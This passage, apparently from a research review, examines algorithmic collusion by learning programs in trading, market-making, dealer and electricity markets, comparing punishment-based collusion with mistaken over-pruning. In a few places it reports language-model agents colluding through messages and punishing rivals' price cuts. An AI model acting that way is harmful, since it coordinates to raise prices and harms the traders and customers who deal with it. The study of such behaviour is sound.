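Economists call such an outcome an experience-based equilibrium. Each program has accurate estimates for the actions it takes regularly, but its estimates for other actions may be wrong, and nothing in its everyday experience contradicts them. Dou and colleagues proved that this kind of collusion can exist at any level of noise and with any number of information-insensitive investors. They call it "artificial stupidity" and call collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence".

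Both kinds fit their definition of collusion, which requires that traders earn profits above the Nash level and that a trader could profit by deviating, which would hurt the others. It does not require enforcement or intent. Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that nobody can collude without an agreement.

### What makes each kind stronger

As noise increases from a very low level, the average profit index falls and then rises again. Noise initially weakens the price trigger by hiding what rivals are doing. At higher levels, it makes the results of aggressive trading more erratic, which strengthens the over-pruning bias. When the standard deviation of noise is between 2.7 and about 20 units, some runs settle on collusion through the price trigger and others on collusion through the bias. Above that range, most of the extra profit comes from the bias.

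In markets with few information-insensitive investors, Dou and colleagues found collusion only through over-pruning. With ξ set to 5, when one algorithm was forced to deviate, its rival did not respond, whether noise was low or high.

| Change | Effect on price-trigger collusion | Effect on over-pruning collusion |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Weaker | Stronger |
| More informed traders, from two to nine | Weaker from four traders onwards | Weaker |
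| Future profits count for more | Stronger | Little effect |
| Higher learning rate α | Depends on how much the programs explore | Stronger |

Price-trigger collusion and over-pruning are different processes, and the clearest sign is how they respond to γ, the weight a program gives future profits. Price-trigger collusion weakens as γ falls, as it did among the pricing programs. Over-pruning involves no threat and continues almost unchanged when γ is very low.

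The learning rate determines how much one unlucky result counts. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.01, the first loss would have lowered the estimate for the aggressive order only to £19,760, and the program would have kept placing that order. Dou and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that profits from over-pruning rise with the learning rate and depend little on exploration. For price-trigger collusion, programs that explore more need a lower learning rate to earn high profits.

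A firm could therefore try to avoid over-pruning by using a better program. The earlier version tested this by letting the programs choose their own learning rates. A program could earn more by learning more carefully while its rivals stayed the same. But its rivals would then have a reason to do the same, and if they all did, the extra profit would disappear. In the simulations, the programs often settled on less careful learning, which kept all their profits high.

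In the main experiments, all the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this similarity makes both kinds of collusion easier, although neither depends on it. Real firms' trading programs might become similar if firms build them on the same underlying models.

### Who pays for the collusion

Dou and colleagues recorded the average profit or loss of each group per round. The market maker roughly broke even every time.

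| ξ | Standard deviation of noise | Each of the two programs | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 500 | 250 | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.54 | About 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would also occur under competition, because informed traders profit from people who know less. When ξ is 500, the formula for the Nash level gives each program a profit of about 49, so collusion accounts for only about 5 of the 54.

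The information-insensitive investors pay almost all of that extra 5 when ξ is 500. A noise trader's average loss is λ times the variance of the noise orders. With λ at 0.002 and a standard deviation of 100, the loss is 0.002 × 100² = 20, which matches the table. The loss is the same whether the programs compete or collude, because their conduct hardly affects λ in this market.

### What happens to the market

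Collusion also makes prices less accurate. In the simple model, two competing traders move the price two-thirds of the way to the true value, while a full cartel moves it only halfway, which leaves an error 50% larger.

Dou and colleagues measured the information in prices by comparing the variance of informed orders with the variance of noise orders. When λ is fixed, each cartel order is three-quarters the size of a competitive one, so this measure falls by about 44%. In the simulations, both kinds of collusion made prices less informative and less accurate, and the effect was larger when the programs' profits were higher. As the number of informed traders increased, the market moved back towards competition.

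Collusion also reduced liquidity, which Dou and colleagues measured by how much a noise order changes the market maker's own holdings. A larger change means lower liquidity. But when ξ is 500, the price impact of an order stays close to 0.002 whatever the programs do, so an ordinary investor would pay almost the same to trade, even though the market maker would be taking on more risk.

Price-trigger collusion also reduces the price information it depends on. The programs can detect aggressive trading only if the price clearly reflects their orders, but when they hold back, the price reflects less of their information. In a 2024 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues concluded that prices could never become perfectly informative in a market dominated by such programs, because more informative prices would make collusion easier.

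## Is this collusion, or a by-product of how the algorithms learn?

Some programs collude, keeping profits high by punishing rivals that compete, while others keep profits high only because they have wrongly learned not to compete. In a test published in October 2026, Q-learners that set prices punished a rival's price cut, but those that traded on private information ignored a rival's aggressive order or barely reacted to it.

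### What high profits and retaliation can show

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs earned far more than the Nash profit and retaliated when a rival cut its price, so the researchers concluded that the programs were colluding. Other economists think these results could be side effects of learning. Tran and Yu list Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) among them.

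High profits alone are weak evidence of collusion, because two programs that explore too little may never discover that competing harder would be more profitable. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) cites work by Abada and his co-authors showing that limited or rapidly declining exploration can produce such profits by itself.

Retaliation is better evidence of collusion, but a firm may also lower its price after a rival does for ordinary competitive reasons. In the market from the pricing experiment, a firm that cares only about the current round would charge about £1.61 if its rival charged £1.78, and about £1.53 if its rival charged £1.60. It would therefore respond to an 18p cut with an 8p cut of its own.

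The program in the earlier example charged about £1.54 after such a cut, which is almost exactly the most profitable price for that round. The suspicious price is the £1.78 it charged before, which was 17p more than would have maximised its profit for the round. It stopped charging that much only when its rival undercut it.

"Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?" (Calvano et al., 2023) addresses this problem, and Epivent and Lambin (2024) contributed to the debate over what a response to a forced price cut can prove. The original experiment offers one good argument that the collusion is genuine. Programs with no memory earned little more than the Nash profit. If high prices came only from a failure to discover undercutting, programs should not have needed a memory to sustain them. A sceptic can reply that memory also makes the task harder, because a program that remembers the last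 round has 3,375 values to estimate instead of 15, and so has more chances to go wrong.

Some mathematical work also suggests that the algorithms can genuinely collude. Koulouris and Campajola report that Bertrand and colleagues (2025) found conditions under which Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma move towards a strategy that punishes defection and then returns to cooperation. In this game, each player gains by defecting, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. However, the two players in the model share a single table of estimates, which rival firms would not do.

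### Is it just how markets work?

Brown objects to the word "collusion" in the trading study by Dou and colleagues. He takes it to mean a secret agreement and to suggest wrongdoing, but the study's abstract says there was no agreement, communication or intent. According to the headline of his article, the study only describes how markets work.

The objection to calling this collusion is partly about definition. Dou (2025) defines AI collusion as self-interested algorithms learning to coordinate and keep coordinating without agreement, communication or even intention. Using another name would not settle whether the behavior leaves other traders worse off.

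The headline's claim is more substantial. Informed traders ordinarily hold back because large orders move the price against them. In the example of the £112 share, this is why each of two competing traders stops at 4,000 shares, so the Nash level already includes that restraint. At the cartel level each trader buys only 3,000 shares, although it could earn another £2,250 that round by buying 4,500.

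Price impact cannot explain why a trader would pass up that profit. Yan Ji, one of Dou's co-authors, notes in HKUST Business School Magazine that informed investors always have an incentive to stop cooperating for short-term gain and cannot easily monitor one another. If they hold back anyway, they either expect competing to leave them worse off later or have misjudged what it would earn.

Brown's objection is stronger against over-pruning, in which each program has separately learned to avoid aggressive orders. The programs are not coordinating in the everyday sense, although they earn more and the people trading with them earn less. Dou and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept, so it does not establish how real markets work.

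### Copying a market to look for punishment

Tran and Yu use a stricter definition than Dou and colleagues. They count high profits as collusion only if a rival responds to a deviation more aggressively than a non-punishing rival would and the deviation is unprofitable. The reason for the response does not matter, so a program that only copies its rival's last price can still enforce a cartel.

Researchers test for enforcement by comparing a running market with a copy in which they force one agent to deviate for a single round. The copy has the same agent histories and the same future random draws, so the two markets differ only in the forced action until the agents react to it.

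Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the researchers make one of them charge 1.63 in the copy. If, in the next round, the other firm charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched its rival's cut.

Tran and Yu added three checks. They tested agents that cannot collude, such as a trader with no rivals or an agent that cares only about the current round. They also changed the scale of the market, for example by multiplying all prices by ten. An agent whose strategy suits the market should adjust, while one following a fixed rule will not. Finally, they instructed some agents to punish deviations, to check that the test could detect punishment.

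### Q-learners punish in pricing but not in trading

The pricing result supports Calvano and colleagues. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the program that cut first lost money overall.

Tran and Yu trained pairs of Q-learners in 600 simulated versions of Kyle's market. The programs restrained their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but when one was forced to deviate, its rival did not measurably respond. The deviating program earned extra profit equal to 23% of one round's Nash profit.

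Other versions of the experiment show why the programs held back. The second column gives the average restraint, where 0 is the Nash level and 1 is the cartel level.

| Trading program | Restraint |
|---|---|
| Standard Q-learner that values future profits | 0.86 |
| Q-learner that ignores future profits | 1.24 |
| Q-learner that also learns from the orders it did not place | −0.10 |

These figures measure how cautiously the programs traded, not how much they earned. The standard programs' profit index was only 0.46. The programs that ignored the future could not have been deterred by the threat of later punishment, yet they traded even more cautiously than a cartel would.

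A program trading alone also placed orders that were too small, which collusion cannot explain because the program had no rival. When it gave no weight to the future, its shortfall was about 0.91 times the square root of the learning rate. That is 35% at the learning rate of 0.15 that Tran and Yu used for trading, and 9% at a rate of 0.01.

The restraint disappeared when the programs updated their estimates for every possible order after each round, a method that Tran and Yu credit to Asker and colleagues. The example of the £112 share shows why. When noise traders pushed the price up by £6, the program lost £4,000 by buying 4,000 shares, but it would have broken even by buying 3,000.

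| Estimated profit | Before the bad luck | After an ordinary update | After updating both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying 4,000 shares | £20,000 | £17,600 | £17,600 |
| Buying 3,000 shares | £18,000 | £18,000 | £16,200 |

When the program updates both estimates, it sticks with the larger order, because the bad luck would have affected the smaller one too. Even if a long unlucky run made it switch, it would keep learning about the larger order and could switch back. But a firm using this method in a live market would need a good estimate of how orders it never placed would have moved the price.

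### What remains of the price trigger

These results support one of the two explanations that Dou and colleagues gave, which attributes collusion in noisy markets to over-pruning. Tran and Yu found the same bias independently. Their finding provides much less evidence about the other explanation, the price trigger.

In Tran and Yu's main trading test, the market maker sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value. Dou and colleagues had already proved that price triggers cannot sustain collusion in such a market.

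Tran and Yu also tested a low-noise market based on the one in which Dou and colleagues had found price-trigger collusion. The rival responded to a forced deviation in the direction expected under a price-trigger strategy. But the response was small, and the deviation was still profitable, earning about 1% of a round's Nash profit. The reported profits imply a Nash-level order of about 167 units for each unit of value. The response averaged 0.41 units on the same scale, or about a quarter of 1% of that order.

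This is a serious difference from the original study, where a forced deviation led both programs to trade aggressively in the next round. If the price trigger were robust, it should have appeared more strongly here. But the new programs had much less collusion to protect, with a profit index of 0.28 compared with about 0.75 in the original low-noise market.

Tran and Yu also used a learning rate of 0.15 instead of the original 0.01, which makes over-pruning worse. Their trading programs could choose among 31 orders, including large sales of an asset that their information showed was underpriced, while the original programs chose among 15 orders close to the Nash and cartel levels. Rerunning the experiment with one of these settings changed at a time could show whether price triggers depend on the narrow choice of orders or the slower learning.

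The test can also miss punishment when traders see only the total of all orders. Tran and Yu instructed pairs of language models to trade aggressively whenever that total suggested that someone had deviated. Noise kept triggering this rule, so the pairs traded about 39% more than they had agreed even when nobody had deviated. They also did not respond clearly to a real deviation. The absence of a clear response in a noisy market therefore does not always rule out an attempt to punish.

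### Habits that look like cartels

Tran and Yu found a clearer example of cartel-like profits without a cartel when they trained a very small language model by self-play in the trading market. The model learned to place an order equal to the asset's value, whatever its rival did. In one version of the market, this rule earned 1.15 times the Nash profit, about as much as a full cartel of two would earn.

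Nobody enforced that outcome, and a trader would have gained 24% of a round's Nash profit by deviating. The model also placed the same order when it traded alone. When Tran and Yu trained it in a market with half as much noise, it learned the same rule, but there the rule made the traders compete far more aggressively than at the Nash level. The rule matched a cartel's orders in the first market only because of that market's scale.

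Models that traded from written instructions made similar mistakes. If noise trading quadruples, a lone informed trader should place an order four times as large, but models that did not reason before answering barely changed theirs. As a result, the same pair of agents could appear highly competitive in one market and trade less aggressively than a cartel in another. Of 140 tests of language-model traders not instructed to punish, only two showed a statistically significant aggressive response, no more than would be expected by chance.

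Of the nine pricing agents working from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, but its average profit was not clearly above the Nash level.

Tran and Yu also question whether collusion explains the link that Fish and colleagues found between an agent's price and its competitor's previous price. They found the same link in a model that was instructed to consider only the current round and so had no incentive to protect a cartel.

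### How enforcement can appear by accident

The small language model did learn to enforce high prices when its training rival kept undercutting it. The rival charged the cartel price in about half of all rounds and 10% to 25% less in the rest. The model learned to match these cuts because matching immediately raised its profit. When copies of the model competed with each other, matching made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

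The enforcement was weak even in those runs. The copies charged slightly more than the cartel price, so a cut of up to 5% was usually profitable even though the rival matched it, while a 20% cut lost money. In one typical pair, a 10% cut immediately gained the deviator 40% of a round's Nash profit, but the rival's matching cut then cost it 43%. A small change in the size of the cut or in how much the agent valued future profit could change whether the cut was profitable.

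The model could have punished a price cut more strongly by starting a costly price war. The training rival would then have stopped cheating for ten rounds, and the model would have earned more overall. But the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities per run, too rarely to learn that it was profitable. Q-learners that tried every price learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, using about thirty times as much experience.

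Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers to a price cut with a price war. The model learned this strategy in all four runs, but in three it later used the strategy only in situations like those where the researchers had forced a price war. This helps explain why studies of algorithmic collusion disagree. Whether a program learns to punish can depend on which actions it happens to try and which rivals it meets in training.

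Tran and Yu warn against reading their results as proof that deployed trading systems are safe. They trained only small language models, and nine training runs are too few to estimate how often enforcement appears (the 95% interval is 14% to 79%). The findings on GPT-5.2 come from only eight sessions. Their test forces a one-round deviation, so it would miss an agent that punishes only repeated deviations. The test also requires a market that researchers can copy.

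### Two programs selling the same asset

Koulouris and Campajola found clearer punishment in a different kind of trading, called optimal execution, where the task is to complete a large order at the lowest cost. Two programs each have to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, and neither has private information. Their sales push the price down, and part of that drop is temporary while the rest is permanent.

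The two programs' combined trading costs would be lowest if both sold 10 units in every period. But each can gain by selling a little earlier, before the other's sales have lowered the price. In the Nash equilibrium, both therefore sell too much at the start.

The table applies the study's price rule to simplified schedules. A program's cost is how much less it receives than if it had sold all its units at the starting price of 10.

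| What happens | First program's cost | Second program's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell 10 units in every period | 13.00 | 13.00 |
| The first moves 2 units from the last period to the first | 12.83 | 13.18 |
| The second responds by moving 3 units from the last period to the second | 13.08 | 12.98 |

The second program's response makes the deviation unprofitable, but it also lowers the second program's own cost. A program could therefore learn this response without needing to deter its rival.

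Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of programs with proximal policy optimisation, the deep-learning method least prone to collusion in the pricing study by Deng and colleagues. Each program had access to past prices and its own trades during each sale, but not to its rival's trades. After 40,000 practice sales, both programs in every pair had lower costs than at the Nash level, though higher than if they had sold evenly.

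To find a profitable deviation, the researchers trained a new program against the average schedule that the pairs had learned. They then forced one of the original programs to copy the new program's first trade and let it follow its own policy afterwards. Its rival responded by selling more in periods two to five and less later on. In all 10,000 test cases, this response cost the program more than it had gained by deviating.

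The rival's own average cost hardly changed. Koulouris and Campajola tried thousands of similar selling schedules and found some that would have cost the rival less and done less harm to the deviator. A perfect profit-maximiser would have chosen one of those, so simple self-interest does not fully explain the response. But an imperfectly trained program might have missed them by accident.

They also looked for the same deviation during training. It became more common until about the 18,000th practice sale and then rarer, which they interpret as a sign that punishment had begun to deter it. But the programs explored less and less until the 30,000th sale, which may explain some of the decline. Too little exploration is a less convincing explanation for the low costs, because every program had tried selling both more and less than the Nash amount in each period in which it had a choice.

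The result is surprising because the selling period is so short. In the earlier example of two traders, the threat of punishment worked because there was always another round. Here the sale ends after ten periods, and the programs have no memory of earlier sales. No later punishment is possible in the last period, so a perfectly rational seller would ignore what happened before. Its rival would expect this, so the threat would not work in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. Any punishment is therefore more likely to be a learned habit than a calculated threat, even though it makes the deviation unprofitable.

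The market was also unusually easy to monitor. Random price moves were almost zero, so a rival's early selling showed up in the price at once. The experiment had only two sellers and tested one deviation. Koulouris and Campajola say researchers should next try noisier prices, more sellers and other deviations.

### Why the answer matters

The cause of high profits determines which remedy will work. If programs punish one another for deviating, a regulator or exchange can try to make deviations harder to see or retaliation harder to carry out. If the programs have wrongly learned to avoid aggressive orders, which is called over-pruning, their owners need to train them better. Some remedies would help with one problem and worsen the other. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, more noise in the price weakened price-trigger collusion but strengthened over-pruning.

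Changes to training have the same limitation. Koulouris and Campajola describe a method by Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) that penalises a program for changing its behaviour in response to past actions. In simulations, it reduced both retaliation and collusive outcomes. The method would be unlikely to change the behaviour of two programs that hold back without watching each other, but having them learn from orders they did not place could.

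Collusion without enforcement should also be easier for a competitor to break, because rivals would not punish a firm whose better-trained program traded more aggressively. But the firm would first have to discover the opportunity.

People who trade against these programs lose the same amount whether punishment or a shared mistake keeps profits high. In the example of the £112 share, sellers receive £106 instead of £108 in both cases. Goldstein (2026) warns that collusion between algorithms can make markets less liquid and prices less informative, and neither effect depends on whether the algorithms intended to collude.

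Who bears the loss depends more on the market. With the fixed price rule that Tran and Yu used for language models, a trading cartel would gain at the market maker's expense. In the execution market, the sellers' restraint does not change the final price, because both must sell everything. The buyers lose by getting smaller discounts along the way. A seller there punishes the other by selling faster while the price is already falling, which also amplifies the fall for a few periods.

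## Which market structures make collusion easier or harder?

Learning programs keep prices high most easily when they have few competitors and all learn in the same way. Other features can either help or hinder collusion. For example, programs that can see one another's prices can punish a rival that undercuts them, but they may also learn more easily that undercutting is profitable.

Most of the trading programs described so far used private information about an asset's value. Market makers instead quote prices to customers who may know more than they do. If market makers settle on a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, everyone who trades with them pays more.

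### Market makers with better-informed customers

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) trained pairs of Q-learning market makers to sell an asset worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability. Each customer values the asset at its true value plus a random personal amount with a standard deviation of 5. The market makers don't know the true value. They quote prices at the same time, and the customer buys at the lower price unless it is more than the asset is worth to her. If the prices are equal, the market makers share the sale.

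The asset is worth 2 on average, but a market maker who charged 2 would lose money because customers buy more often when the asset is worth 4. Economists call this adverse selection. Market makers break even at the competitive price of 2.68, where customers buy about 60% of the time when the asset is worth 4 and 30% of the time when it is worth nothing. In theory, two market makers are enough to bring the price down to this level, since either could win every sale by charging slightly less than the other.

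The market-making programs chose from 139 prices, spaced 0.1 apart, and each pair served a million customers. Across 1,000 runs, the final price averaged 4.97, and every run ended above the competitive price. That average was 2.97 above the asset's average value, over four times the 0.68 gap under competition.

The programs charged these prices because they had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They could not have been punishing price cuts, because they had no memory of past prices. When both charge 5.00, each earns an average of 0.30 per customer. A program that cuts its price to 4.90 wins every sale and earns an average of 0.59, but its results vary widely from customer to customer. The probabilities in the table are calculated from the model.

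| What happens after a program undercuts with 4.90 | Chance | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| The customer does not buy | 70.4% | 0 |
| The customer buys and the asset is worth 4 | 21.4% | 0.90 |
| The customer buys and the asset is worth 0 | 8.2% | 4.90 |

Two-thirds of the average profit comes from the few customers who pay 4.90 for a worthless asset, and the programs' random experiments try each price only about 90 times, so luck strongly affects which prices look best. Undercutting also becomes less rewarding as prices fall. If both programs charge 3.50, cutting to 3.40 adds only about 0.11 to the average profit. The average price in the simulations fell for roughly the first 20,000 customers, then stopped falling as the programs experimented less. Colliard and colleagues connect this to the mistaken collusion that Dou and colleagues found among informed traders.

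To measure the effect of adverse selection, Colliard and colleagues also simulated a market in which customers bought equally often but their purchases revealed nothing about the asset's value. The competitive price in that market is 2. The market-making programs quoted higher prices to informed customers than to uninformed ones, but made less profit on each sale to them. Colliard and colleagues explain that profits vary less when customers are informed, which makes it easier for the programs to learn to undercut each other.

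The programs also responded unevenly to shocks. After training, they soon raised their prices when the researchers made the asset's value more volatile, but did not lower them when the researchers made it less volatile. Higher volatility reduces the profit from the current price until another price appears more profitable, while lower volatility increases that profit and so gives the programs no reason to switch. Programs like these might therefore widen their gaps during a crisis and keep them wide after it ends.

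### Dealers with an inventory to manage

*Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023) studies a market in which customers ask several dealers for quotes and trade directly with one of them. The dealers both buy and sell, and the customers have no private information. The dealers' main risk comes from inventory, the amount of the asset they have bought but not yet sold, or sold without owning. Larger inventories cost more to hold, and no dealer may hold or owe more than five units. A dealer that has bought too much should lower both its buying and selling prices, which discourages sellers and attracts buyers.

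Cont and Xiong used the Nash level as the competitive benchmark. They calculated it by having each dealer repeatedly choose its best quotes against the other's latest ones, and they also estimated the quotes a cartel would choose. They trained two dealers with deep reinforcement learning in 100 runs of 250,000 customer requests each. Each dealer used only its own inventory, quotes and profits.

The programs learned to adjust their prices to their inventories as the theory predicts. But their quotes were further from the market price than the Nash quotes at every inventory level, and further than the cartel's at most levels. The programs also earned more than they would have at the Nash equilibrium.

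Cont and Xiong call this tacit collusion, but they did not test whether the dealers punished price cuts. After training, each dealer's quotes depended only on its own inventory, so it had no direct way to respond to a rival's price. Quotes wider than a cartel's also suggest a mistake, since both dealers could earn more by charging less. The cartel benchmark is an approximation, however. The training itself may have contributed, because the programs started with the quotes of a dealer that has no competitors. Doubling the training left the quotes at about the same level.

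*Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022), which models market makers as Q-learners, suggests that dealer markets may reach collusion much faster than online shops because dealers quote prices far more often than shops change theirs. At one request a second, a dealer would receive 250,000 requests in less than three days.

### The smallest price step

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022) studied how an exchange's tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change, affects learning algorithms. They proved that in a simple game between two identical players, many such algorithms end up at a Nash outcome. They also found that algorithms acting as market makers tacitly collude to earn extra profit.

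A large tick (the minimum price increment) can make a high price a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two market makers break even selling a share at £100, and both charge £100.10. They split the sales, so each earns an average of 5p for every share customers buy. If the tick is 10p, the next price down is £100, which earns nothing, so neither undercuts. If the tick is 1p, a market maker can charge £100.09, win every sale and earn 9p a share.

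With two market makers, undercutting is profitable only when their profit margin is more than two ticks. A 10p tick can therefore support a margin of up to 20p, compared with 2p for a 1p tick. These margins are part of the Nash level, so customers can pay them even without collusion.

A very small tick creates a different problem, because programs that learn by trial and error then have more prices to test. In the simulated market with 139 prices, reducing the tick from 0.1 to 0.01 would give each program 1,381 prices, and the same number of random experiments would test each price about nine times instead of 90. Colliard and colleagues found that once the tick is small enough, the effect of this reduced testing outweighs the greater reward for undercutting, and the gap between the market makers' price and the asset's value grows. An exchange that reduced its tick to encourage competition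 could therefore make prices less competitive, though the finding comes from one simulation.

### The number of competitors

More competitors generally make high prices harder to sustain. Each extra member of a cartel makes undercutting the others more tempting, because the one who does it takes sales from more rivals. Undercutting also brings a larger reward when programs overcharge by mistake, which makes the mistake easier to discover.

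The following figures apply the model of informed customers to market makers who all charge 5.00. They show the average profit per customer.

| Number of market makers | Each one's profit at 5.00 | Profit from undercutting with 4.90 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Colliard and colleagues found that prices moved closer to the competitive level as they added market makers. They note that Brogaard and Garriott (2019) saw a similar pattern when high-frequency market makers began trading Canadian stocks. Standard theory does not predict this, because in its models two market makers compete as hard as ten.

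In the dealer market, programs with two, four or nine rivals quoted lower prices than programs with one, at every inventory level. But Cont and Xiong found no clear further fall beyond three dealers, and quotes mostly stayed above the Nash level. They suspect that the larger groups needed more training, since programs in a group of ten lost money for most of their training. After training, a dealer in that group with a full inventory charged on average 1.35 basis points (hundredths of 1%) less than the market price to sell its stock. A dealer with a full inventory and only one rival charged 0.47 basis points more than the market price.

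The pricing experiments by Calvano and colleagues and the experiments with informed traders show the same pattern. In all these simulations, adding competitors reduced overcharging but did not reliably end it.

### What rivals can see

Punishment works better when rivals can see a deviation. In the earlier example of the £112 share, large noise orders hid deviations so well that no price trigger could make them unprofitable. If the traders could see each other's orders, a deviation that gained £2,250 would certainly lead to later losses worth £38,000, with a γ of 0.95.

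In the low-noise simulations by Dou and colleagues, collusion depended on seeing the previous price, which supports this. But the follow-up to the original pricing experiment showed that programs can still punish one another without perfect information.

However, greater visibility could reduce overcharging by programs that overcharge by mistake. A market maker that saw every rival's quote could work out which sales it would have won at a lower price without trying that price. Tran and Yu found that traders stopped holding back when they learned how orders they had not placed would have turned out. Hiding quotes to keep programs from punishing rivals' price cuts could therefore make mistaken overcharging last longer.

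### Whether agents can communicate

A communication channel could make collusion easier by letting agents agree on a price immediately instead of finding one by trial and error. Agents could also use it to explain an unusual price move, so that a chance event would not start a price war. But an agreement does not remove the incentive to deviate, so the agents would still need some way to check on one another.

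The evidence on communication comes mainly from LLM agents, which can send messages in ordinary language. In the Andon Labs experiment mentioned earlier, agents used messages to collude. Tran and Yu also cite work by Agrawal and co-authors (2025) on LLM agents coordinating in auctions. LLM agents can charge high prices even when they cannot talk, so researchers need to run the same market with and without a messaging channel to measure the effect of communication.

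### Same or different programs

Programs that learn in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. If two identical market makers stop experimenting at the same time, both may keep overcharging because neither tests lower prices. A program that learns differently might still be testing them and start winning the sales.

*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a study that tested several learning algorithms. High prices appeared in some settings, but seemed to require competitors to use the same algorithm and start learning at the same time. High prices also developed very slowly, so the study's researchers concluded that such collusion was extremely unlikely in financial markets and did not need regulators' attention.

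In two experiments described earlier, mixing programs made high prices harder to sustain. Re-matched pairs in the study by Calvano and colleagues lost extra profit but soon recovered much of it, and LLM agents that faced Q-learners failed to raise prices.

This evidence does not fully support the conclusion that regulators need not worry. Firms may end up with similar programs, for example by buying the same software, and competition may not push them to choose different ones. In another version of their model, Colliard and colleagues let market makers choose how fast their programs learned and how long they experimented, and found that neither had reason to change its original settings. A program that experiments for longer loses money on bad prices. It also undercuts its rival more often, which is profitable until the rival lowers its own price and both earn less.

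### Capacity limits in electricity markets

Competition is weaker when a firm's rivals cannot supply more customers. Electricity markets are a good place to study this because power lines have limited capacity. When a line is full, a cheap generator on one side cannot replace an expensive one on the other. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, August 2026) tested how these limits affect learning programs.

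The simulated network has four generators with a combined capacity of 157 megawatts. Customers use between 66 and 96 megawatts whatever the price. If there were no limits on how much power the lines can carry, any three generators could supply all the customers, and no generator would be essential. Those limits may make some places depend on a particular generator, which can then charge more without colluding.

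In every round, each program submits a bid giving the prices at which its generator will supply power. A market operator then chooses the cheapest combination of supply that the transmission lines can carry and sets a price for each location. Each program receives those prices and its own results, but not its rivals' bids. The competitive benchmark is the price that would result if every generator bid its true cost. Even without collusion, the Nash level could be higher than this benchmark if a generator is hard to replace.

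Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs in 18 markets, covering every combination of three levels of demand, three levels of difference in generators' costs, and lines with or without limits. Prices were modestly above the benchmark when the lines had no limits and much higher when they did. In the markets with limits, prices rose furthest above the benchmark where demand was high and generators' costs were similar.

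The researchers then chose three of the markets with line limits for closer study and applied three tests for tacit collusion:

- **Punishment:** They forced one program to bid for the highest immediate profit. Collusive rivals should lower their bids for a while, reducing its profit, and then raise them again.
- **Short-sightedness:** They retrained the programs to care very little about future profits and removed most of their memory. This should make collusion harder to learn.
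- **Profitable deviations:** Starting from the learned bids, they made the generators take turns choosing the bid with the highest immediate profit. If the original bids were collusive, the first deviations should increase profits, but continued competition should leave the generators worse off.

| Test | Two markets with low demand | One market with medium demand |
|---|---|---|
| Do rivals punish a deviation and later return to high bids? | Yes | No |
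| Does the punishment disappear when programs are short-sighted? | Yes | There was none to lose |
| Do deviations increase profits at first and reduce them later? | Yes | No |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the results in the two low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion, while line limits probably explain the high prices in the third market. In one of the low-demand markets, only two of the three rivals punished the deviator. The third rival seems to have let the other two bear the cost of punishment.

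The second test is less convincing than the table suggests. The researchers expected short-sighted programs to bid more competitively, but their bids did not consistently fall, even though the punishment disappeared. Line limits therefore probably kept some prices high without any threat of punishment. The training may also have made coordination easier, because the part of each program that estimated future profits could use market-wide information that rival firms would not normally share.

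Capacity limits may also weaken punishment, because a generator running near its limit cannot take many sales from a rival that deviates. This could help explain why punishment appeared only when demand was low and generators had more capacity to spare, but three markets are too few to be sure. Deng and colleagues, who judged collusion only by prices, also found that the pricing programs they trained colluded most reliably when production was limited.

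Market makers have capacity limits too. In Cont and Xiong's model, a dealer that already holds five units stops buying. If forced selling filled most dealers' inventories during a crisis, the remaining dealers could bid very low prices with little competition, even if none had learned to collude.

### How the features compare

| Feature | Effect on keeping prices high | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
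| More competitors | Harder | Fairly strong: several simulations agree, and a study of Canadian stocks found a similar pattern |
| Better-informed customers | Harder: prices are higher, but profit per sale is lower | **One simulation** |
| Smaller price step | Harder at first, but easier once the step is very small | Theory supports the first effect; the second rests on **one simulation** |
| Rivals' actions are easier to see | Easier if programs punish deviations; possibly harder if they overcharge by mistake | Moderate for punishment; indirect for mistakes |
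| Agents can communicate | Probably easier | Weak: little direct comparison of markets with and without a channel |
| Competitors use different programs | Harder | Moderate: several simulations agree, but programs can adapt to new rivals |
| Tight limits on power lines | Prices are higher, but the effect on punishment is unclear | **One simulation**, with closer tests in three of its 18 markets |

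## What has been seen in real markets?

People have colluded in financial markets, and both people and programs with fixed rules have amplified price moves. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a learning system doing either. The closest evidence comes from German petrol stations whose profit margins rose after they apparently adopted pricing software.

### Nasdaq's missing eighths

In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, popular shares often had dozens of competing dealers, each displaying the prices at which it would buy and sell. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

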